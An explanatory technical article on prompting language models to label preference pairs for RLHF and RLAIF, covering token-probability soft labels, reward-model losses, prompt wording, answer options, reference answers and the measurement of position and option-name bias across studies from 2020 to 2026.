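# Prompting a language model to label preferences: position bias, rationales and calibrated probabilities

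## How a language model is made to label preferences

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models need many such labels because much of what they want from a model cannot be tested automatically. A program can check arithmetic or run code, but it cannot check in the same way whether a summary is faithful or advice is helpful, so developers have traditionally asked people to compare the responses.

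Preference labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that already does the task passably, sample two responses to each of many prompts, and have human annotators choose the better response in each pair. They use those choices to train a reward model, which gives a single response a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce responses that score highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, called the labeller, replaces the human annotators, and the other steps stay the same.

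Cost is the plainest reason to use a language model instead of human annotators. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of labelling one pair of summaries at 2023 prices. GPT-4 cost about $0.06, for two queries of 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Google Cloud's human annotation service cost about $0.67, for reading 304 words. The estimate leaves out training the annotators and setting up the model.

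### One pair, from prompt to probability

One pair of summaries from the same study covers a post by a Reddit user who has adopted two kittens, finds that they carry a parasite, and asks whether the agency must refund the fee. Summary 1 is more detailed, but it names a particular parasite that the post does not name. Summary 2 is short and safe. Two careful people could disagree about which is better.

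The labelling prompt opens with a preamble that describes the task. The shortest preamble describes the model as an expert summary rater and instructs it to output 1 or 2 to indicate the better summary. Developers can add a few worked examples after the preamble. The post, Summary 1 and Summary 2 follow, each under its own label. The prompt ends with the string "Preferred Summary=".

That last string does much of the work. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and after "Preferred Summary=" the natural continuations are "1" and "2". The developers therefore do not need the model to write anything. They read off the log-probabilities of those two tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that these are −0.60 for "1" and −1.45 for "2". As ordinary probabilities they are 0.55 and 0.23, and the missing 0.22 lies on tokens that answer nothing, such as a space or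 a line break. A softmax removes this remainder by rescaling the two numbers so that they add up to one:

p = e^(−0.60) / (e^(−0.60) + e^(−1.45)) = 0.549 / (0.549 + 0.235) = 0.70

The resulting preference probability is 0.70 for Summary 1 and 0.30 for Summary 2. It can also be expressed as log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which are often easier to calculate with. Here the log-odds are log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, which equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, −0.60 − (−1.45). Log-odds of zero mean the two responses are equally preferred; otherwise, the sign shows which one is preferred.

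Developers can keep the 0.70 as a soft label or round it to 1, a hard label that marks Summary 1 as the winner. They could also let the model answer in free text and extract its verdict from that. Lee and colleagues chose the softmax because it is simple to implement and because a soft label carries more information than a hard one. A soft label is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that Summary 1 is actually preferred in about 70% of the pairs labelled 0.7.

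The procedure has two common additions. The order of the responses can shift the model's answer (position bias), so Lee and colleagues query the model once in each order and average the two results. They also tried asking the model to write a comparison of the responses (a rationale) before reading off the two tokens.

### What the reward model learns from a label

Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y on prompt x, and Δ for the gap between the scores of the two responses, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The sigmoid function, σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), turns this gap into the reward model's own probability that response 1 is better. When a hard label names response 1 the winner, training minimises

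L = −log σ(Δ)

This loss falls as the winner's score rises further above the loser's, however wide the gap already is, but it never reaches zero.

For a soft label p, Lee and colleagues use the cross-entropy between the label and the reward model's probability:

L = −[p log σ(Δ) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ))]

With p = 1 the second term vanishes and the hard-label loss returns. With p = 0.70 the loss has a lowest point, where σ(Δ) = 0.70 and the gap equals the label's log-odds, 0.85. Beyond that point the loss rises again, as the kitten pair shows:

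| Score gap Δ | Reward model's probability for Summary 1 | Loss, hard label | Loss, soft label 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.22 |

A hard label thus pushes the scores apart whether the choice is close or obvious, while a soft label sets a target for the gap between them. In practice, a reward model has to fit many thousands of pairs and will not hit each target exactly, but training still pushes the scores in the directions shown in the table. Errors in the labeller's confidence therefore carry over into the scores. If a labeller returns 0.98 when 0.70 would be right, the target gap is nearly 4 instead of 0.85.

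### The two founding studies

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they gave the labeller written principles instead. The prompt is a multiple-choice question, preceded by a few solved examples. It presents a conversation between a person and an assistant, states a principle, lists the two candidate responses as options (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, after finding that a mixture gave a more robust reward model than a single principle. They computed the label from the log-probabilities of (A) and (B), normalised as shown above.

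The labeller produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, one for each prompt in a collection designed to provoke bad behaviour. People had written 42,496 of those prompts, and a language model had generated the other 140,335. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues still used human labels, on 135,296 comparisons, and they trained one reward model on both sets. Before relying on the labeller, they tested it on 438 comparisons for which they had chosen the better response themselves.

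Lee and colleagues at Google objected that this work had not directly compared human with AI feedback, so they compared the two on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The summaries came from an OpenAI dataset of 92,000 comparisons, and the dialogues from two Anthropic datasets with more than 40,000 training examples each. Every pair already had a human label, so the researchers could train one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels. They generated the AI labels with three sizes of PaLM 2, a model family Google released in 2023. These models had been tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained by reinforcement learning. To compare labelling prompts quickly, the researchers used samples of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task.

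The labellers in both studies are far weaker than current models, so their error rates are only of historical interest. The procedure is still relevant, as are the questions the two studies raised about wording, order and confidence.

### Agreement, and how often people agree

The usual score for a labeller is agreement, the share of pairs on which its choice matches the human choice. Lee and colleagues call this "AI labeler alignment" and compute it after rounding each soft label to a single winner. Rounding makes a label of 0.51 count the same as one of 0.99, so agreement doesn't measure calibration. Guessing gives 50%. On the summaries, the largest PaLM 2 reached 78.0%, the middle size 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%.

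Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the rate at which human annotators agreed with one another on the summarisation data, which they give as 73–77%. They took this range from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that collected the labels. The two ends of the range measure different things. Hired annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Hired annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives almost the same figure, 72.6%, for annotators who compared responses to general instructions.

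Rates like these limit agreement to well below 100%. Even an ideal labeller, one that always picks the response most people would pick, loses a point whenever the one annotator who labelled the pair held the minority view. If opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair, a 72% agreement rate between two annotators means that each sides with the majority about 83% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72), so the ideal labeller scores 83%. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it scores only 72%. Its score on a given dataset should lie between these two figures, provided that annotators judge independently. Stiennon and colleagues reduced this noise by replacing one annotator's label with the majority of three, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

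PaLM 2's 78% is only loosely comparable with the human rates of 73–77%, because Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs on which the human annotator had expressed high confidence (the two lowest or two highest points of a nine-point scale). The human rates come from pairs without that filter. People agree more often on easier pairs. In the OpenAI study, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. The human rate on the filtered pairs is therefore probably higher than 77%, so the result does not show that PaLM 2 matched human annotators, although it does show that the model labelled far better than chance on pairs where people had a clear view.

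Agreement figures from different datasets are a poor basis for ranking labellers, because the difficulty of the pairs alone changed agreement among the OpenAI researchers by about fifteen points. Comparisons on the same pairs are safer, but small differences can still come from sampling error, which is about 1.4 percentage points either way with 3,500 pairs and agreement near 78%. Two prompts tested on the same pairs share part of that error, so a gap of one or two points between them may be real, but it is weak evidence that one prompt is better.

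### Labellers in 2025 and 2026

Model-made labels are now an ordinary part of training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline close to the original pattern. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of responses four times, with the responses randomly assigned the names A and B. The developers averaged the four judgments and discarded close calls by keeping only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, then trained a helpfulness reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs. They measured the strength of each preference through repeated judgments, whereas Lee and colleagues read it from token probabilities.

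Other developers have the labeller score each response separately and then build pairs from the scores. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b scored four responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used a similar scheme with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its developers collected no human preference labels because they lacked the resources. Both projects used the pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on winners and losers without a separate reward model.

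In a third arrangement, the labeller scores responses during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues had already tried a version in which PaLM 2 rated each response from 1 to 10, with the ten possible scores weighted by their token probabilities. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is a language model trained to reason about two responses, give each a helpfulness score and rank the pair. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies this type of judge to every pair of responses that the model in training produces for a prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the separate scoring model and has the model in training also judge responses against written rubrics. Its developers train both abilities jointly, using what they describe as a minimal set of human annotations.

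## Instructions, examples and answer options in the labelling prompt

The developer of a labeller writes the instructions, any worked examples and the list of permitted answers, which stay the same for every pair of responses. The developer also decides whether the labeller sees anything besides the prompt and the two responses. These choices affect every label in the dataset, so a badly worded criterion can produce the same error thousands of times, whereas individual annotators' mistakes partly cancel out.

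### A bare question or detailed criteria

Lee and colleagues wrote two preambles for the summarisation task. The "Base" preamble, described earlier, is just a short instruction to choose the better summary. The "Detailed" preamble resembles the guidelines that human annotators usually receive. It defines a good summary and describes four axes: coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary is accurate, for example, if it adds nothing that the post lacks, doesn't mix up people and isn't misleading. In the kitten pair, Summary 1 does worse on accuracy, because it names a parasite that the post doesn't, but better on coverage. The preamble gives no weights for the axes, so the labeller has to decide which matters more.

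The detailed preamble raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% on harmlessness, but lowered it from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness. Sampling error is about 1.4 points either way, so these results are weak. When the labeller also wrote a rationale, the detailed preamble's advantage on summaries shrank to half a point (78.0% against 77.5%), and on helpfulness it did worse than the bare question (67.8% against 69.1%). Lee and colleagues suggest that summarisation gains more from instructions because it is the more complex task, but they did not test this explanation.

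Small differences in agreement may still matter after training. Lee and colleagues trained one summarisation model on labels from the bare question and another on labels from the detailed preamble with a rationale. Human evaluators preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The preamble and the rationale changed together, so their effects can't be separated. However, the reward model trained on the bare-question labels matched held-out human preferences more often than the other reward model (77.9% against 74.2%).

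General advice on prompt writing can make a working prompt worse. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added generic rules to working prompts for two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One task was to answer from supplied documents with correct citations. Qwen passed 26 of 30 cases with the original prompt but only 9 of 30 when the rules came at the end of the user's message. Stricter instructions about output format, however, helped both models extract structured data. Neither task was preference labelling, and 30 cases is a small sample, but the fall is far too large for chance to explain. A developer who rewrites a labelling prompt should therefore test the old and new versions on the same human-labelled pairs.

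### Drawing a principle at random

Bai and colleagues dealt with the wording problem differently, by drawing one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. They also drew a principle separately for each solved example in the prompt.

The reward model's input doesn't include the principle that produced each label, so its best prediction for a pair is the average of the labels that all 16 principles would have produced. Suppose that twelve principles would give Response A a preference probability of 0.8 and the other four would give it 0.4. The average is (12 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.4)/16 = 0.70, and training pushes the reward model towards this value if the data contains enough similar pairs. Asking one question per pair therefore has roughly the same effect as asking all 16, and a quirk in the wording of one principle affects only about one label in sixteen.

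The evidence that this helps is thin. Bai and colleagues describe the gain in robustness as a qualitative finding and give no figures for it. They did test the effect of the number of principles at an earlier stage, in which the model rewrites its own harmful responses, and found that using more had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. That result may not apply to labelling, because comparing two responses is a different task from rewriting one.

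The content of the principles also mattered, though this too was a qualitative judgment. Some of the trained models scolded users or added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reworded principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive responses, and the behaviour seemed to improve.

### Worked examples

A worked example shows the labeller a post, two summaries and the correct answer. Lee and colleagues picked high-quality examples by hand to cover a range of topics. The table gives agreement for prompts without rationales.

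| Preamble | Worked examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | – | – |

Adding examples improved agreement only on harmlessness, by 2.7 points with two examples and the bare question. When the examples included rationales, agreement on harmlessness instead fell from 70.1% with no examples to 69.2% with two. On summaries, one or two examples changed agreement little, but eight lowered it by 7.6 points, far more than sampling error could explain. The long prompts still fitted within the model's input limit, so truncation was not the cause.

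To check whether they had simply chosen bad examples, Lee and colleagues ran the one-example prompt on summaries ten times, with a different randomly selected example each time. The best run reached 76.1%, the same as with no example. Their explanation is that the labeller already understood summarisation and helpfulness well enough that examples were unhelpful or distracting. The ten runs do not test that explanation or show why eight examples made the results so much worse.

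The wording of the harmlessness prompt may also explain the gain on that task. The question is which response is *most harmful*, yet the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=". In one of its examples, a person asks how to embezzle money, and the correct answer is the response that explains how. Without an example, a model could easily take "preferred" to mean the better response. The examples may have helped mainly by clearing up this ambiguity, in which case a plainer question would work as well. A simple test of this conjecture is to reword the ending and see whether the examples still help.

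### Two answers, three or five

The labeller also needs a list of permitted answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared several such lists. Their labellers were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which its developers trained specifically to evaluate other models. All four date from 2024 or earlier.

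Wang and colleagues used two collections of human-checked response pairs. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and its overall score is the average of the four category scores. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions with responses from several models, which yield 1,814 pairs. They measured accuracy on the 1,132 pairs where the human judges unanimously chose a winner. A labeller earned one point for the right response, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong response. The researchers showed the labeller each pair in both orders and merged the results.

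The two-option prompt allowed only "A is better" or "B is better". The three-option prompt added a tie, and the five-option prompt also separated slightly better from significantly better. Wang and colleagues numbered the options from 2 to −2, weighted each number by the probability the labeller assigned to that option, and used the sign of the sum as the choice.

| Labeller | Test set | Rationale first | Two options | Three options | Five options |
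|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | yes | 74.2% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | no | 68.6% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | yes | 80.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | no | 76.5% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | yes | 88.6% | 88.9% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | no | 90.5% | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | yes | 87.3% | 86.6% | 84.7% |
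| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | no | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.8% |

In every row, Llama did best with two options, and without a rationale the five-point scale lowered its accuracy by 10 points or more. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, apart from a drop of 2.6 points in one row. A stronger labeller can evidently handle a finer scale, but the finer scale did not make GPT-4o noticeably more accurate.

### Whether to offer a tie

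These accuracy figures are a poor test of the tie option, because every pair used to calculate them has a winner. A labeller that calls a tie on such a pair gets half a point, so it scores higher on average by guessing whenever it is more than 50% confident. Real datasets also contain pairs that people find equally good.

Wang and colleagues' second measure is fairer on this point. It is the squared error between the labeller's preference probability and the average human judgment, with a tie counted as 0.5, averaged over all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs. Without a rationale, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.101 with two options to 0.097 with three and 0.087 with five, but Llama's rose from 0.135 with two to 0.155 with three and 0.153 with five. On RewardBench, which has no ties, five options raised GPT-4o's error from 0.077 to 0.106. The evidence for extra options therefore comes from one strong labeller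 on one dataset.

A developer who can read token probabilities has less need for a tie option, since a preference probability near 0.5 already indicates a near-tie. If a labeller puts 0.30 on A, 0.50 on a tie and 0.20 on B, its written verdict is a tie, even though it rates A as slightly more likely than B. Counting the tie as half a win for each side gives A a preference probability of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, while dropping the tie and rescaling the rest gives 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The two rules give the reward model different targets, so the developer has to use one throughout.

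When the labeller gives only a written verdict, a tie option at least keeps it from having to name a winner when neither response is better. The developer can then discard the tied pair or train on it with a soft label of 0.5. The 0.5 label pulls the two responses' scores together, which is only right if the responses are equally good. Discarding the pair avoids this. Formatting failures can also look like ties. Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever they found no valid verdict, and had to drop the brackets from the required answer format because the small models often left them out. For training data, it is safer to count such failures separately and remove them.

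Instead of choosing directly between two responses, the model can score each one. Llama did better with scores. On RewardBench, it reached 79.3% when it scored each response from 1 to 9 in a separate query, 76.8% when it scored both in one query, and at most 74.2% when it chose directly. GPT-4o did best with the direct choice, reaching 90.5%, compared with 88.0% and 87.6% for the two scoring methods. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two responses requires a more capable model.

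However, scoring each response separately brings back the problem of ties. When the researchers took only the most likely score for each response, Llama's scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs and GPT-4o's on 17%. When they instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, the better response scored higher on roughly 70% of those tied pairs.

### What to show the labeller

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer must decide whether to show it to the labeller. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested the effect of showing this reasoning to ten judge models on questions of fact and mathematics. Each model judged whether a single answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the answerer's reasoning added.

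The small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of one set of factual questions correctly. When it judged those same answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it, and its accuracy as a judge fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. Among stronger judges, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-4o stayed at 74.0%. On a second factual set, which required several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not improve. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers.

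Accuracy can hide the damage on easy questions, where most answers are correct. On grade-school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were right, the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but only because the model accepted 99% of all answers.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, and most judges then rejected more answers. The judges were therefore reacting partly to how smoothly the reasoning read, which is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. They didn't compare pairs of answers or write reasoning of their own, so the study is only indirect evidence about preference labelling. Still, a developer with a weak labeller has good reason to remove the reasoning and show only the final responses, especially when only one of them includes reasoning.

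A reference answer is a much safer addition. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, used gpt-3.5-turbo to label responses to Chinese and English prompts, then had people check 500 pairs from each main category. The labeller had compared the responses in writing and scored them in both orders, yet its accuracy varied widely:

| Category | Basic labelling | With a check against the standard answer |
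|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | not used |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% | not used |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |

On multiple-choice questions, the labeller did no better than chance. Li and colleagues found that it favoured detailed, attractively written responses over correct ones. The model they trained on these labels learned the same preference. Human evaluators preferred its responses to those of the untrained model more often than before, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points.

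In their remedy, the labeller first extracts the final answer from each response and checks it against the standard answer. A correct response is preferred to a wrong one. If both are correct, the labeller compares their reasoning step by step, and if both are wrong, the pair counts as a tie and is left out of training. The cost of labelling a prompt with nine responses rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. The model trained on the new labels scored 2.08 points higher on satisfaction than the starting model. That gain amounts to five prompts in a test set of 240, and the researchers had also added training data on harmful requests, so the labelling accuracies are stronger evidence.

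Later labellers fail on other kinds of prompt. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o chose correctly on 93.6% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which consist of mathematics and code, when it gave no rationale. It was weakest on hard chat, at 79.4%, compared with 98.3% on ordinary chat. Llama, with a rationale, scored 90.5% on ordinary chat and 50.0% on hard chat. An overall agreement figure doesn't show these gaps, so developers need to measure agreement separately for each kind of prompt they plan to label.

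## Position bias: what it is and how it is measured

Every labelling prompt has to put one response before the other. A labeller has position bias if this order changes its preference, meaning that Response X has a different probability of winning when it comes first than when it comes second. Both prompts contain the same responses and instructions, so a labeller that judged only the content would have the same preference in both cases.

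The reward model's input doesn't include the order in which the responses were shown, so the model cannot correct for position bias. If the order is random, the bias acts as noise in the labels, because each response gains from it about as often as it loses. If one kind of response usually comes first, the bias becomes a systematic error, and the reward model learns to score that kind of response too high or too low. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that PandaLM, a collection of response pairs with human labels, originally had such a one-sided order.

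### A constant added to the log-odds

Let d be the labeller's log-odds for X over Y without any effect of order. It represents the difference in quality as the labeller assesses it. The simplest model of position bias adds a constant b to the log-odds of whichever response comes first:

X first: log-odds for X = d + b

X second: log-odds for X = d − b

A positive b favours the first response, and a negative b favours the second. Statisticians have used this model for paired comparisons since the 1970s. Cai and colleagues apply it to language models, with a separate b for each labeller.

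Two queries, one in each order, are enough to find both unknowns. Half the sum of the two log-odds is d, and half their difference is b. In the kitten pair, Summary 1 came first and received a preference probability of 0.70, or log-odds of 0.85. Suppose that it receives only 0.40 when it comes second, or log-odds of −0.41. Then

d = (0.85 − 0.41)/2 = 0.22

b = (0.85 + 0.41)/2 = 0.63

Without the effect of order, the labeller would prefer Summary 1 with a probability of about 0.55. The order affects the label more than this small difference in quality does, so the labeller prefers whichever summary comes first.

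A single query gives only the sum d + b. Log-odds of 0.85 could mean a clear preference and no bias, or no preference and a strong bias. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this and illustrate it with simulated labellers whose bias they had set. Their estimate of the bias settled close to the true value when they used both orders, but stayed far from it when they used only one.

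Swapping a pair is the simplest way to separate quality from order, but Cai and colleagues show that a loop of comparisons also works. Suppose the labeller compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, with the first-named item shown first each time. The three quality differences cancel, so the three log-odds add to 3b. A developer could therefore estimate the bias from old labels collected in only one order. This works only if b is the same for every pair and the labeller's preferences behave like differences between fixed scores.

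### Why close pairs suffer most

A constant shift in log-odds changes the probability by very different amounts, depending on how far apart the responses are. The table shows this for b = 0.5.

| Quality difference d | Probability that X wins when first | Probability that X wins when second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

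Swapping the order changes the more likely winner only when |d| is smaller than |b|. Even a slight bias therefore decides the likely winner of an evenly matched pair, but a strong bias may not change it when one response is clearly better. Cai and colleagues cite *Judging the Judges* by Shi and colleagues (2025) for the finding that sensitivity to order varies with the difficulty of the comparison, the labeller and the task.

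Measured position bias therefore depends on which pairs are tested. If most pairs in the test set have a clear winner, the labeller will seem more consistent than it will be when comparing two samples from the same model, which are often close in quality. Developers get a more realistic figure by testing on a sample of the pairs they intend to label.

### Separating position from option names

In the usual prompt, the response shown first is always named "1" or "A", even after the developer swaps the responses. A preference for the first position therefore looks the same as option-name bias, which is a preference for the name itself.

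To tell them apart, the developer has to vary the names independently of the order. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, did this with four prompts per pair. If n is a constant that the name "A" adds to a response's log-odds, the model becomes:

| Prompt | Place of X | Name of X | Log-odds for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | A | d + b + n |
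| 2 | first | B | d + b − n |
| 3 | second | A | d − b + n |
| 4 | second | B | d − b − n |

The average of all four log-odds is d. Adding the log-odds from prompts 1 and 2, subtracting those from prompts 3 and 4, and dividing by four gives b. Adding the log-odds from prompts 1 and 3, subtracting those from prompts 2 and 4, and dividing by four gives n.

The four measurements have only three unknowns, so they also allow a check on the additive model. The response called "A" comes first in prompts 1 and 4, as readers expect, while "B" comes first in prompts 2 and 3. If the sum of measurements 1 and 4 differs from the sum of measurements 2 and 3 by more than noise, the unusual layout itself is affecting the preference, and b and n don't simply add.

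An ordinary swap test uses only prompts 1 and 4. Half their difference is b + n, so the test measures the two leans together. Opposite leans can offset each other, so a labeller with b = 0.4 and n = −0.4 scores zero on this test but shows a strong lean once the developer changes the names. A developer who always uses the same layout needs only the sum, and swapping the order cancels it. The separate values matter for explaining the bias, or when the developer shuffles the names without shuffling the order.

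### Changes of verdict without a steady lean

Labellers can also contradict themselves for reasons unrelated to order. If a model samples its written answers at random, the same prompt can produce "A" on one attempt and "B" on the next. A developer who queries a pair once in each order may mistake this randomness for position bias. Reading the token probabilities avoids the problem. Setting the sampling temperature to zero mostly avoids it too, because the model then chooses its most likely token every time.

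The effect of order can also vary from pair to pair. A labeller might favour the first response on one pair and the second on another, without favouring either position overall. A single constant b does not describe this variation. To test how much it harms an analysis that assumes a constant, Cai and colleagues simulated four labellers ranking ten models and let the effect of order vary between pairs with a standard deviation of up to 1 on the log-odds scale. The match between the estimated and true rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings), fell from about 0.98 to 0.93. The constant was still useful as an average, although it described many individual pairs poorly.

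### What the usual measures show

Many studies have only written verdicts, so they count outcomes instead of calculating b. They query each pair in both orders and record the share of pairs in which the same position wins twice. Consistency is the share in which the same response wins twice. Without ties, the two shares add up to 100%. To measure the direction of the bias, the studies take the pairs in which the same position won twice and calculate how often it was the first position.

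The rate at which a labeller picks the same position in both orders is not enough to measure position bias. A labeller that tosses a coin picks the first position twice on a quarter of the pairs and the second position twice on another quarter, so its rate is 50%. Only the even split between first and second shows that it favours neither position.

An unbiased model can also appear position-biased if its verdicts are sampled. Suppose it gives the better response a probability p in either order, and samples a verdict independently for each order. It will pick the same position both times on 2p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is 42% when p is 0.7 and 18% when p is 0.9. A high rate of repeated positions may therefore come from uncertainty and random sampling.

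Subtracting the number of pairs on which second place won twice from the number on which first place won twice removes this illusion. The result reflects how much more often the labeller chose first place than second over all queries, because pairs with a consistent winner contribute one choice of each position and cancel out. This net lean is close to zero for the coin and for the unbiased sampler. It can miss order effects that favour first place on some pairs and second place on others, so a developer needs both the rate and the direction.

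Ties complicate the count. A labeller that chooses the second response in one order and declares a tie in the other has changed its verdict without repeating a position. Cai and colleagues left out ties, but warned that they can also carry information about position if a labeller declares them more often in one order. The proportion of ties ranged from 0.2% to 17.5% among their labellers on one dataset. Repeated positions, consistent choices and pairs with a tie should therefore be counted separately.

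### PaLM 2 in 2023

Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 models their summary pairs in both orders, using the detailed preamble and a rationale, and measured how often each model chose the same position twice. The largest model did so on 18% of the pairs, the middle size on 21% and the smallest on 56%. When the largest model repeated a position, it was the first 94% of the time. For the middle and smallest models, it was the second 91% and 99% of the time, respectively.

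The table combines these rates and directions and adds two artificial labellers for comparison. One is the coin, and the other picks the first response 90% of the time regardless of content. Cai and colleagues used this second type to test their method.

| Labeller | Same position twice | First place twice | Second place twice | First place's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
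| 90% first, whatever the content | 82% | 81% | 1% | 90% |
| PaLM 2, largest | 18% | 17% | 1% | 58% |
| PaLM 2, middle | 21% | 2% | 19% | 41% |
| PaLM 2, smallest | 56% | 1% | 55% | 23% |

The smallest model chose the same position in both orders on 56% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected from a fair coin. But 99% of those repeated choices were for the second position, whereas a fair coin would have split them evenly. The content also had some effect on the model's choices. If it had none, a coin weighted 67 to 33 towards the second position could match the 56% rate, but only 81% of its repeated choices would be for that position. The pattern fits a labeller that chooses the second summary unless the first is clearly better.

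Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models judge the content more faithfully because they are more capable, but three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a general rule. The rates would probably have been higher without the filter for confident human labels. The summaries kept the names "1" and "2" in both orders, so the figures include any option-name bias.

### Labellers in 2026

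Zhang and colleagues tested three more recent models on SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries that they converted into pairs. The models ran at a temperature of zero and could answer "A", "B" or a tie. The table covers only pairs for which the verdict changed with the order of the summaries. The last column gives the fitted b, which is twice the coefficient Zhang and colleagues report, because they define it on half the scale.

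| Labeller | Pairs with a changed verdict | First place twice | Second place twice | Neither | Fitted b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −4.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.22 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders 795 times, and all but one of those choices were for the second position. If the counts come from the 1,000 comparisons used in another of the paper's SummEval analyses, Haiku chose the second position both times on 79% of all pairs, GPT-4o-mini on 27% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 7%. Taken literally, Haiku's b of −4.70 means that a response shown first has an even chance of being chosen only if Haiku would otherwise prefer it with a probability of 99%. Zhang and colleagues fitted the b values to written verdicts, not token probabilities, so the values are more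 reliable for ranking the models than as exact log-odds.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is harder to classify. It probably leans slightly towards second place, since a fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 68 to 38 less than 1% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues call it effectively free of position bias, because the uncertainty range around its fitted value includes zero. The 38 cases that favoured first place also suggest that the effect of order varied between pairs, because with a constant b and no random sampling, all 106 cases would favour the same position.

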